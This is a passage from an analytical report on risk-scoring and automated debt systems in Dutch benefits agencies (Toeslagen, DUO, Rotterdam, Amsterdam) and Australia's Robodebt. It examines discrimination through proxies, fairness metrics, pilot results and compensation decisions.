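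Officials used the flag differently in the two groups. When they had stopped the benefit, they flagged 91 of 100 people in the model's group and 51 of 100 in the rule's group. When they had left the benefit unchanged, they flagged three in the model's group and 27 in the rule's group. The study plays down the flag because officials seldom asked for new evidence afterwards, in seven of the 233 cases from the model and none of the 186 from the rule. But waiting for an official can matter to a family even if nobody asks for another document. Toeslagen has since deleted all flags more than a year old and tightened the conditions for setting them.

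The office upheld 69% of objections in the model's group and 63% in the rule's group, which suggests that many of the contested decisions were wrong or could not stand once the applicant supplied more information. But only about one person in eight objected or asked for a revision. Those who did may have had stronger cases, or more time and better records, so the success rate can't be applied to decisions that nobody challenged.

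### What the comparison leaves open

Toeslagen chose the files by outcome, so they cannot be used to compare how often the two routes led to a cut. If officials had stopped 40% of the model's cases and 10% of the rule's, the sample would still contain 100 stopped benefits from each. The 233 flags in 600 files are also not an estimate of how often officials flagged people picked by the model, because stopped, unchanged and raised benefits were not equally common in reality.

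The agency's own staff coded the files. Two outside professors, the psychologist Rick van Baaren and the statistician Peter van der Heijden, guided the design and endorsed the report. Their involvement offers some protection against staff interpreting the files in the agency's favour, but it could not correct errors in the files. If the office had lost a payslip, the file might show only that the applicant had not fully replied. The coders also did not reassess any case or check whether the model should have selected it.

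The comparison failed for rent benefit. Toeslagen's comparison group was 600 people whom an official had already flagged for manual handling after an earlier check. That check was often recent, so the office usually still had the information it needed and sent only 12 of them a letter asking for documents, compared with 423 of the 600 people the model had picked. The study calls the comparison group unsuitable and suggests using the childcare comparison instead, since the rent and childcare files the model picked looked alike. The childcare comparison is a weak substitute, because nobody knows how people picked for a rent check by some other route would have fared.

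The "high benefit, high risk" rule was not a neutral baseline either. It used the same data preparation as the model, and the government's auditor, Auditdienst Rijk, found that the rule was one of the marks that could lead officials to demand more evidence than usual. Belastingdienst's *Onderzoeksrapport ADR* (2021), a letter to parliament about the audit, lists it with the watch list and the flag for manual handling. The study therefore compares two groups that the office already regarded as risky. The two professors noted that the approach may have been needlessly harsh in all the groups, and advised Toeslagen to define harshness and work out how to monitor it.

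If the check was equally harsh however people were selected, selection itself exposed them to the harm. The government later recognised as victims of the scandal 146 of 500 people in the model's group and 145 of 500 in the rule's group. These figures exclude the 100 files in each group that Toeslagen had chosen because the people were recognised victims. Recognition may stem from dealings with the office in another year, so the figures do not measure the harm done by this particular check. They do suggest that a readable selection rule gave people little protection from what happened after they were selected.

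The coders found no mention of nationality or criminal records in any of the 2,400 files for the two benefits. Toeslagen concluded that such data had not influenced the manual handling. This does not show whether the selection was discriminatory, because the model had used the citizenship indicator before an official opened the file.

### Stopping the benefit in the reminder letter

When information was missing, the law required the office to ask for it in writing. If the reply was incomplete or did not come, the office had to send a reminder with a deadline, and it could stop the benefit only after that deadline had passed.

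In some of its work processes, Toeslagen stopped the benefit and sent the reminder at the same time. Staff called this the "stop-reminder letter". Applicants still had a deadline to reply, but a full reply could only get the payments restarted. The reminder therefore could not prevent wrongful stops, as it was meant to.

*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* gives no count of these letters, but shows that most people who had not fully replied got no reminder (150 of 221 in the childcare group selected by the model and 183 of 197 in the one selected by the rule). Toeslagen no longer uses the combined letter.

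### When a large debt counted as gross negligence

A person who had to repay a benefit could ask for a personal payment plan, with monthly amounts that took account of what they could afford. The tax authority refused this to anyone with the label "intent or gross negligence". Officials could apply the label if they suspected that someone had deliberately given false information, or if information was missing. A person with the label had to repay everything within 24 months and could also be excluded from a voluntary debt settlement.

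The authority used debt thresholds to limit its workload. Normally, people below the threshold got a personal plan, and officials assessed people above it for intent or gross negligence. From 10 to 22 February 2016, however, the collection centre skipped the assessment and automatically applied the label to people with childcare debts above €3,000 a year and to people who owed €5,000 or more in total on the other benefits. According to Belastingdienst, the only aim was to keep the backlog manageable. During that period, 990 people received the label, 920 of them without an assessment. The authority then raised the threshold to €10,000 and resumed assessing cases above it.

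In the earlier invented example, a parent lost her whole €9,600 benefit because she had underpaid the nursery by €100. During those twelve days, a debt of that size would have triggered the label automatically, and she would have had to repay €400 a month for two years, whatever her income. The threshold was supposed to stand in for a judgment about her intentions, but it used only the size of her debt, which was that large because of the strict legal test. Once an official had her file, the model's score played no part in either step.

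Officials applied the label after 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare selections (11.8%) and 612 of the 66,828 rent selections (0.9%). Fines were rarer, with 136 in childcare and 34 in rent. The study suggests that the thresholds may explain why the label was so much more common in childcare. Childcare debts can be very large, and a threshold based on the amount owed will catch more of them even when an official assesses the case. The twelve days of automatic labelling can't account for most of the 3,085 labels, because they affected only 990 people, not all of whom were childcare cases. The auditor also found that many of the staff who assessed requests for payment plans were new or temporary and knew little about debt collection.

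It remains unclear how much the model contributed. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged in 2023 that it did not know whether the labels resulted from the checks that followed selection. The 2024 study left out the label because the files the coders used did not record it. The comparison with the fixed rule therefore omits one of the most damaging things that could happen to a selected person.

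### Replacing the model with written criteria

Toeslagen started work on a successor in 2020 and decided not to reuse the old examples of correct and incorrect applications. Staff instead wrote a list of indicators without learned weights, and a match with any one of them can send an application to a manual check. The office calls this set of selection rules a model too.

In the first pilot, officials knew why each case was on the list. They handled only 150 rent applications between April and December 2021, according to internal notes published with Ministerie van Financiën's *Verzenden Kamerbrief IGB-Huur* (2025), rather than the 500 that parliament had heard about. Both officials and applicants liked knowing the reason for the check, and applicants valued being able to discuss it by telephone. But these conversations took time, and Toeslagen kept paying the benefit during the check, so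 anyone who was receiving too much owed more each month. Withholding the money would have prevented this, but people whose applications were correct would have had to wait for their benefit.

A second pilot followed in 2024 under the new name IGB-huur, short for "indication-based handling of rent benefit". Toeslagen selected 2,400 cases over seven months, two thirds of them using nine criteria and one third at random. The criteria included a rent at or just below the legal maximum and a large difference between the rents reported by the tenant and the landlord. None used nationality or any other personal characteristic.

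Officials had warned the junior minister that the criteria might still select some groups too often, and that people in those groups could then face repayments they would otherwise have escaped. They offered the option to select and assess cases without correcting any benefits. The minister chose to run the full process, with an evaluation halfway through.

That evaluation found that people without Dutch nationality made up 14% of rent benefit recipients but 24% of those whom the criteria had selected, which made them about twice as likely to be selected as Dutch citizens. The old model's ratio for rent was about six, so the disparity was smaller under rules that people had written without nationality, but it remained. The criteria also more often selected younger people, single people without children and people with high rents relative to their incomes. Officials could not yet tell whether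 the differences reflected real errors or a bias in the selection. Toeslagen continued the pilot but postponed the final award for all 2,400 applicants, so that it could still reverse the corrections if the selection proved unfair. This was a safeguard, although a household might have had to live on a reduced payment in the meantime.

After the pilot, Toeslagen kept two criteria. One selects people who appear to own the home for which they claim rent benefit, since owners have no right to it. The other selects people who share an address with someone they have a relationship with but have not included in their household. Both led to corrections more often than random selection did. The old model's 60 to 70% had no such benchmark. Two more criteria were still awaiting analysis in May 2025 and could be added later. One flags a large change in the rent reported for the same home. The other compares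 the tenant's figure with the landlord's, an independent source. Toeslagen dropped the other five because it could not establish that they worked, because the law on rent benefit was about to change, or both.

Junior minister Palmen-Schlangen (2025) told parliament in a letter of 19 May 2025, *Ingebruikname van het selectiemodel IGB-Huur*, that the office would start using the new system on 1 June. The letter says the two criteria ensure that the system does not select particular groups more often in an unfair or unexplained way. An internal note from a week earlier says only that the criteria show no unexpected bias. This more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because a pilot can miss a bias that exists. The office plans to keep drawing some cases at random, which should allow it to notice if the pattern changes.

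### Compensation

Parents harmed by the childcare benefit checks can apply for compensation from a government recovery organisation, the Uitvoeringsorganisatie Herstel Toeslagen, including when the harm followed a selection by the model. By January 2024 it had recognised about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 selected people as victims. The ministry left open in 2023, and again in December 2024, whether the government owed people something for the use of the model itself. In December 2024 it said it was watching the compensation schemes under discussion at the tax authority and at DUO, the student finance agency.

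On 2 July 2025 the Ministerie van Financiën (2025) told parliament that the findings gave no reason for "further measures". The letter does not name compensation, but that was the measure still under consideration. The ministry relied partly on the 2024 study's finding that the handling was no harsher than in other checks. It also argued that nobody could establish how much a single indicator such as nationality had affected the scores, and repeated its earlier claim that changing one trait would probably have spared few people from selection.

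These are poor grounds for refusing. The 2024 study took no position on whether the model had selected people rightly, so it can't show that the selection did them no wrong. Information about the indicators is missing at least partly because of the office's own record-keeping, and its absence does not show that nationality had no effect. The data protection authority found the nationality indicator discriminatory without needing to know its exact weight, and €1 million of its €2.75 million fine was for that indicator. The decision matters most for people whom the model selected only for rent benefit, because the recovery organisation's scheme is for parents harmed over childcare benefit. About 72% of the selections were for rent benefit.

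## Student grants, Rotterdam and Amsterdam: changing or limiting the risk score

When Toeslagen gave up its learned model, it switched to criteria written by staff. DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, already worked that way. From 2012 to 2023 it used a points table to help decide which students to investigate. In 2024 the education minister apologised on the government's behalf because the checks had indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background. Rotterdam and Amsterdam built learned models for welfare and tried to make the scores themselves acceptable. Rotterdam repeatedly changed its list of variables. Amsterdam left out sensitive data, reweighted its training examples and tested the result on live applications.

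### DUO's table of points

DUO pays a grant to students who live away from their parents, and some students register at an address where they don't live in order to get it. To find them, DUO gave every recipient a score. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, reproduce the full formula:

risk score = R1 × (R2 + R3)

R1 depends on the type of education. It is 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational training, 1.1 for the higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R2 comes from a table that combines the student's age with the distance to the parents' address. It runs from 120, for a student aged 18 or under in the same postcode as the parents, down to 5, for a student aged 25 or over who lives more than 50 kilometres away. R3 adds up to 30 points for some students over 20, depending on how old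 they were when they left home and when they moved to their current address. DUO counted a score of 60 or more as high risk. If DUO didn't know the distance, the score was zero.

For example, two 21-year-olds who differ only in their course could each live three kilometres from their parents, with an R2 of 65 and no R3 points. The one in basic vocational training would score 78 and be high risk, while the one at university would score 52 and not be high risk.

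DUO commissioned the Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit to find out where these numbers came from. According to the foundation's report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), staff and investigators chose the criteria by drawing on experience and common sense and by looking through lists of students. In 2010 DUO then set the weights using data on 934 students, but nobody documented how it had chosen the students or what the analysis found. The profile therefore falls between a hand-written score and a learned one, because people picked the criteria and fixed the table, but past cases helped to set the points. If investigators had picked the 934 by hand, the groups they distrusted most could have ended up with the highest weights. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* quotes an official finding that in 2010 DUO staff mainly chose vocational students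 "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for home visits.

### The effect on students with a migration background

DUO held no data on migration background, so for a long time nobody could measure the effect directly. In May 2024 the national statistics office supplied group totals, which Algorithm Audit analysed in an addendum to its report. In 2014, 22% of the 248,650 grant recipients had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or at least one parent had been born outside Europe. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compares them with students of Dutch origin:

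| 2014 | Likelihood compared with students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| High-risk score | 2.0 times |
| Selected for a home visit | 6.2 times |
| Selected for a home visit, among students with a high-risk score | 5.5 times |
| Home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times |

Two of the three main criteria, type of education and distance from parents, worked as proxies for a non-European background. About 63% of students in basic vocational training had a non-European background, compared with 13% at university. The share was 42% among students living within a kilometre of their parents but in a different postcode, and 11% among those living more than 50 kilometres away. Age worked in the opposite direction, because students with a non-European background were older on average and the table gave older students fewer points, but this did not cancel out the effect of the other two criteria.

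The table accounts for only part of the disparity, since most of it arose after scoring. A DUO employee went through each region's list, roughly from the highest score down, and chose whom to visit. The employee could see names and addresses and had written instructions, some of which excluded groups such as couples, single parents and residents of student houses. DUO had exempted student houses after checks on 366 residents in Groningen found little misuse and ran into practical and legal difficulties. The exemption was sensible, but Algorithm Audit mentions it as one way the instructions may have widened the gap. Exempting student houses would shift checks towards students with a migration background if fewer of them live there. The researchers found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, though they did not study how the disparity in this step arose.

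Staff also had instructions to look for students registered near their parents, although this had already raised those students' risk scores. In 2014, students in the same postcode as their parents had 3.7 times the average score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit. Algorithm Audit thinks the repeated criterion probably caused this difference. For these students, human selection largely repeated the criterion instead of adding judgment as intended.

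An audit of the 2019 risk scores alone would have found no overall disadvantage for students with a non-European background. They were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score (0.9 times as likely), but 3.6 times as likely to be selected. Many had a score of zero because they had come to the Netherlands without their parents or because DUO didn't know their parents' address.

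### Why the hit rate did not settle the matter

Investigators found misuse about ten times as often among students DUO selected as in random samples. The rates were 38.9% and 35.3% for students selected in 2014 and 2019, and 3.6% and 3.8% for random samples from 2014 and 2017. This is a much better case for selection than Toeslagen could make, because it includes a random benchmark. But these rates reflect the whole process, including the choices staff made from the list and the home visits that followed. Journalists found serious problems with those visits and with the inquiries among neighbours, on which DUO relied when it reclaimed grants.

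Algorithm Audit also used the same random samples to test the individual criteria. Distance was consistently linked with misuse, at least in some bands. Age had no consistent link, and education had one in 2014 but not in 2017. The samples contained 387 and 293 students, and misuse was below 4%, so each test rests on perhaps a dozen cases and can't rule out a real link. The results do mean that DUO had no good evidence for giving vocational students more points. DUO had drawn the samples mainly to measure how well the checks worked and how much money it was still losing.

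We also cannot tell from the selected cases whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often. In 2014 they made up 86% of the students DUO found misusing it, but DUO had also checked them for misuse far more often. The random samples are too small to settle the question.

The minister's apology came with a €61 million compensation plan. The data protection authority also found that DUO had broken the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because it had no objective justification for the distinctions it made between students. According to DataGuidance, a legal news service, DUO selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022. The authority's reasoning covers more students than the apology did. In remarks reported in Privacy-Web's *DUO discrimineerde met risicoscore fraudeaanpak*, it argued that an unjustified distinction is discrimination even if it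 is unrelated to origin. By that reasoning, a vocational student with Dutch parents also has grounds for complaint. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) also counts vocational students among those harmed, and calls for strict regulation of risk profiling.

### What visible rules add

Anyone with the table can work out a student's score in a minute, which is an advantage over Toeslagen's model, which a parliamentary inquiry could not reconstruct. But DUO's criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and court judgments. Algorithm Audit found no sign that members of parliament, the ministry, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about bias in them during most of that time. After the childcare benefits scandal, DUO checked whether the profile directly used a protected characteristic, correctly concluded that it did not, and left the profile unchanged.

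The rules were readable, but their effect depended on who lived where and who took which course, which the table does not show. Holstege and colleagues tested software that can be used without this information. It groups students by the characteristics in the file and identifies groups with unusually many high-risk scores. In the 2014 data, it found a cluster of mainly vocational students living near their parents, half of whom had high-risk scores, compared with 3% in a cluster made up entirely of university students. The method is useful when an agency has no data on origin, but here the score depended almost entirely on the characteristics used for the grouping, so the clusters mostly reproduce information already in the table. Holstege and colleagues needed the statistics office's totals to estimate that 41% of the first cluster and 10% of the second had a non-European background.

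An older, hand-written score had even less evidence to support it. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used the *fraudescorekaart*, or fraud scorecard, over two decades. It was a spreadsheet with a short program that gave welfare recipients points for characteristics such as driving a taxi, having little education or living in a "risk neighbourhood". No scientific evidence supported the weights, and no outsider had ever validated them. In some municipalities, a high score led to frequent checks and unannounced home visits. Officials withdrew the scorecard nationally in 2020, and internal emails show they worried about how it would look after the childcare scandal. Some municipalities kept using the same calculation in another program, DPS-Matrix, and four of them agreed to stop after journalists contacted them.

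Replacing a learned model with a written score therefore removes one source of error, the automatic fitting to past labels, and makes the reasons for a score easier to find, but it doesn't show that those reasons are good. A committee can assign points to taxi drivers without looking at any outcomes, while a statistician training a model has to compare its predictions with some outcomes, however flawed. Toeslagen avoided part of this problem in its newer rent checks by comparing its written criteria with random selection and then dropping most of them.

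### Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam used a learned model from 2017 to 2021 to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over in 2018. The model was a gradient boosting machine made of 500 small decision trees, built in sequence so that each new tree corrected some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree applied up to nine tests to a person's data, such as their age or how long they had lived at their address, and produced a number. The model added up these numbers and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1.

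The city gave the model 315 variables, including age, sex, neighbourhood, debts, relationships, around 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' impressions of people's appearance and attitude. It trained the model on 12,707 earlier investigations, in which the "fraud" label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate deception. Officials ranked recipients by score and referred people from the top tenth for investigation, about 1,000 a year on average. They picked others at random or by theme, such as single men in a particular neighbourhood. Those selected had to produce bank statements or let investigators into their homes. City staff made the decisions about benefits and sometimes found nothing wrong.

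Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the model and its code and reconstructed the scoring with the magazine WIRED. The city withheld the training data but accidentally included it in the source code of some charts. With the model and the data, the journalists could run two tests. One compared the scores of real groups, such as parents and people without children. The other scored two copies of the data that differed only in one characteristic, changed for everybody, to isolate that characteristic's effect on the score.

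When the journalists set everyone's Dutch to poor, 2.2 times as many people reached the high-risk threshold as when they set it to good. Setting everyone's sex to female made people 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as setting it to male. Parents were in the high-risk group at almost 1.7 times the expected rate. Several traits together had a much stronger effect, and a profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as that of a single Dutch man.

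*This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), the Pulitzer Center's republication of the WIRED story, shows the effect on one person, Pepita Ceelie, whom the model had selected in 2021. She typed her own details into the reconstruction. Changing the sex from male to female raised her score from a little above 0.4 to 0.51, and adding her adult son and her divorce raised it to 0.64. The real investigation had lasted more than five months and found no wrongdoing, but during it she had to explain a €150 birthday present from her brother. Oran, another recipient, also had a high score, but the city had selected him for the same process through a plain rule, its theme of single men. It deducted €6,000 from his benefits and refunded the money only after he had cleared his name through two court appeals.

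The reconstruction has limits. The journalists did not have the fraud labels, so they could not test whether the groups with higher scores also had more errors. About half the people in the training data had a recorded violation, compared with an estimated 21% of all recipients, so the exact ratios would differ in the real population. But the city's own documents provide little evidence in the model's defence, since they rate it only 50% better than random selection. If random checks find violations in 21 cases out of 100, checks guided by the model would find them in about 32.

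Rotterdam's code contained a script to test whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have identified the biases before it started by examining the categories it was recording. That seems right for language and sex, but it is less clear for combinations of variables, because a list of 315 variable names does not show how 500 trees will use them together.

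### Why deleting a variable leaves its proxies

Rotterdam changed its selection of variables four times before it stopped using the model. It also eventually acknowledged that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. But when a variable is deleted, a learned model can still recover much of the same information from the remaining variables.

Suppose a city has records of 1,000 migrants and 1,000 other residents. Past investigators recorded errors for 30% of the migrants and 10% of the others, either because migrants made more mistakes or because investigators checked them more closely. The city deletes migrant status from the records but keeps the result of a language test, which 800 of the migrants and 200 of the others have not passed. To keep the example simple, the test result is related to errors only through migrant status.

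Among the 1,000 people who have not passed the test, the records contain 260 errors, 240 by migrants and 20 by others, a rate of 26%. Among those who have passed, they contain 140 errors, 60 by migrants and 80 by others, a rate of 14%. A model trained on the test result will learn those two rates. If the city investigates everyone who scores above 20%, it will investigate 80% of the migrants and 20% of the others, even though it has no record of who is a migrant.

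More generally, if p is the share of migrants among people with a given set of permitted characteristics, the model's score for them will be

30% × p + 10% × (1 − p).

With only the language test, p is 0.8 or 0.2. Adding neighbourhood, household size and time at the current address moves p towards 1 for many migrants and towards 0 for many others. Their scores then approach 30% and 10%, the rates the model would have learned if the city had deleted nothing. The deletion also gives a new group an unfair score, the 200 non-migrants who haven't passed the test. Rotterdam itself pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands have low literacy.

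In the reconstruction, parents were over-represented among the high scores by a factor of almost 1.7, but when Lighthouse Reports changed only whether a person had a child, the factor was 1.09. Most of the difference came from other characteristics that parents tend to share, such as a past relationship. Deleting the parenthood variable would have left those in place, and retraining might have given them more weight. By contrast, women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing sex alone produced a gap of almost 0.02, because women's other characteristics partly offset the penalty. Deleting a variable can therefore change a disparity by much more or much less than a comparison of averages suggests.

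DUO's table had the same weakness even though it wasn't learned from data, because people had chosen proxies by hand. Deleting every proxy is rarely an option, because most facts that help predict errors are also more common in some groups than in others. Rotterdam paused its model in 2021, after its audit office criticised the risk of bias and the city's own tests found bias that the city could not remove. By 2023 the city was selecting people at random while it worked on a replacement.

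### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam began work on Smart Check in 2019 and knew about most of these failures, having once used the fraud scorecard itself. The model would screen new welfare applications. Normally a caseworker reads each one and sends suspicious cases to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. According to Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, more than half of those investigations find nothing. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find problems in a higher share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

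The designers chose an explainable boosting machine, a learned model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so that staff could see what raised or lowered a score. The model used 15 characteristics, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age. It also left out postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

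The training data were a weaker point. The city used about 3,400 past investigations and acknowledged that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

Amsterdam also had to decide what fair meant. Lighthouse Reports, which later obtained the model and had the city run tests on the underlying data, shows how the answer varies with the measure. These are results for the first version:

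| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That measure is the share of each group's applicants who are wrongly flagged, which is the harm per head in the invented benefits office example at the start (for non-Dutch applicants, 53.0% flagged × 33.3% wrong = 17.7%). If the city equalises this burden but flags one group more often, a larger share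 of its flags on the other group must be wrong. It can avoid this only by also flagging both groups at the same rate.

### Reweighting the examples

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The model did not use nationality or sex as inputs, so the disparities must have come from the permitted characteristics and the old labels.

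The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few agencies do. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training examples. Among applicants who had warranted investigation, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. They did the reverse for applicants who had needed no investigation. The invented city shows why this can work where deletion fails. Its records contain 300 errors by 1,000 migrants and 100 errors by 1,000 others. If each migrant's error counts as two thirds of a case and each other resident's error counts as two, both groups have 200 weighted errors. Similar weights on the correct cases bring each group's weighted total back to 1,000. The weighted error rate is now 20% in both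 groups, so whether someone has passed the language test no longer helps the model predict errors.

The method has two drawbacks. The city must know people's nationality to calculate the weights, even though the model may not use it, and DUO could not have done this with its own data. Using the method also means deciding that the recorded difference between the groups should not count. If investigators caused the difference, ignoring it corrects an injustice, but if it was real, the model loses information, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell which is true.

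On the test data, the method made the false-flag rates for Western and non-Western nationalities almost equal, as the designers wanted. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The disadvantage for parents, which the city had not examined, grew too. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal averages for migrants could still hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular neighbourhoods.

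### The live pilot

In 2023 Amsterdam ran almost 1,600 real applications through the model. (The city's register entry gives the dates as April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August.) The model flagged more people than the ordinary process did and was no better at finding the cases that should be flagged. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

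The extra flags can be explained by the training data, in which half the cases were suspicious. A model trained on such data tends to give high scores in a population where few cases are suspicious, and Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the new applicants may have differed from the old ones. With 1,600 applications, a 22% difference between two groups could also be partly chance.

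Sources also conflict on how directly the model was compared with caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods, the model fully replaced the ordinary screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If that is right, the comparison relied on caseworkers' results from an earlier period. In either case, investigators judged which flags were wrong, and the city knew that these judgments were partly subjective.

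In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, acknowledged that the city could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. The project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

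An official with the authority to stop the system did so because of its results in a test on new cases. The excluded variables, the fairness target and the threshold had all worked as designed, but none of the system's internal rules would have stopped it from flagging people.

### Whether the city should have continued

De Koning and others on the team wanted about twelve more months. Their case is stronger than it looks from the pilot's results. They had set out to test whether the model worked and had published enough for outsiders to check it, and at least one of the faults was easy to fix. They had also measured the bias of the existing process, which, unlike the pilot, could not simply be ended. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, objects that ending the pilot was "a decision to go back to the analog process", which has its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks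 why people hold software to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

The critics objected mainly to the project's purpose. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but in March 2022 it called for the project to end. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Zwart considered it illegitimate to judge people by data about the past behaviour of others, however carefully the city balanced the errors. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find residents who were missing out on benefits they were owed. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, did not defend the caseworkers either, and the council had always said that the existing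 process was discriminatory.

Caseworkers already screened every application, and until 2007 the city had visited every applicant at home, so the objection about proportionality is weaker than it sounds. A model that halved the number of needless investigations would have been an improvement for the people the council represents. But Smart Check increased the number of investigations, and the team had no evidence that another year would reverse that. Given those results, the city was right to stop using it on applicants, though more tests with no consequences for them, as in the first trial, would have put nobody at risk.

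Berkers' point about the caseworkers still applies. The city returned to a screening process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

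## Robodebt: a rule that produced false debts without a learned model

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian scheme Robodebt searched for past overpayments of income support. It matched tax records with benefit records and applied fixed business rules to the differences. It had no learned model or risk score, so it can't show whether rules constrain a model, but it does show that explicit rules can produce false debts on their own.

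A royal commission, an independent inquiry that can compel witnesses, investigated the scheme in 2022 and 2023 and hired the consulting firm Deloitte to study the technology. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Publications* page lists Deloitte's report, *Use of data and automation in the Robodebt Scheme*, and a set of maps showing how data moved between the tax office and the benefits department. Elea Wurth, the Deloitte partner who did the study, gave evidence that she had found no artificial intelligence, only a "relatively basic" automation system that could not learn from mistakes (The New Daily, 2023). The commission agreed, describing business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action" (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). Once coded, the rules stayed in force until a person changed them.

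### From a tax record to a debt

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, ran the scheme. The main account of how it worked is the overview chapter of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), available in full in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The usual sequence was:

1. The tax office gave the department the yearly income that employers had reported for each person.
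2. Software compared this with the income the person had declared to the department, fortnight by fortnight, while on benefit.
3. If the two differed, the department wrote to the person and told them to explain the difference online.
4. If the person did not reply, did not explain the difference or agreed with the tax figure, the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given.
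5. If the averaged income for a fortnight was more than the person could earn before losing benefit, the system treated the difference in benefit as an overpayment and raised a debt, often with a 10% penalty.

The department then took the money from current benefits, set up repayments, sent in debt collectors or seized tax refunds.

The period in step 4 was often the whole financial year, because employers did not have to state it more precisely. The system had some other rules for people's varied circumstances, but none dealt with the basic problem that a yearly total does not show when someone earned the money.

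### The arithmetic of a false debt

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year and then loses her job. For the other 13 she earns nothing, truthfully declares that she has no income, and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefit. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight.

Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

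| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | no claim | A$50 |

Her debt is

13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = 13 × A$450 = A$5,850.

She actually owes nothing. The department would demand 90% of what it had paid her, and a 10% penalty would bring the bill to A$6,435.

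Every input in this example is accurate, and the software divides correctly. The tax data are also independent of the woman's declarations, which the department wants to check, because the data come from her employer. But their coverage is inadequate, because her entitlement depends on her income in a particular fortnight and the data contain only her income for the year.

If her employer had reported that she worked only in the first half of the year, the system would have spread the A$26,000 over those 13 fortnights, found no income in the others, and raised no debt. Two people with identical earnings could therefore face very different debts because their employers had filled in a form differently.

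Averaging could also inflate a real debt. If the woman had earned A$300 in each of the last 13 fortnights and concealed it, she would owe A$100 for each one, or A$1,300. Her yearly income would be A$29,900, which averages A$1,150 a fortnight, enough to reduce the benefit to nothing. The system would bill her A$6,500, five times what she owed. Averaging could also miss real debts. Someone on benefit all year who concealed A$200 of earnings in every second fortnight would owe A$650, but their average of A$100 a fortnight would be within the limit.

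The online system also had more ordinary faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Better software could have fixed these faults without changing the A$5,850 debt.

### What staff had checked before, and what later versions restored

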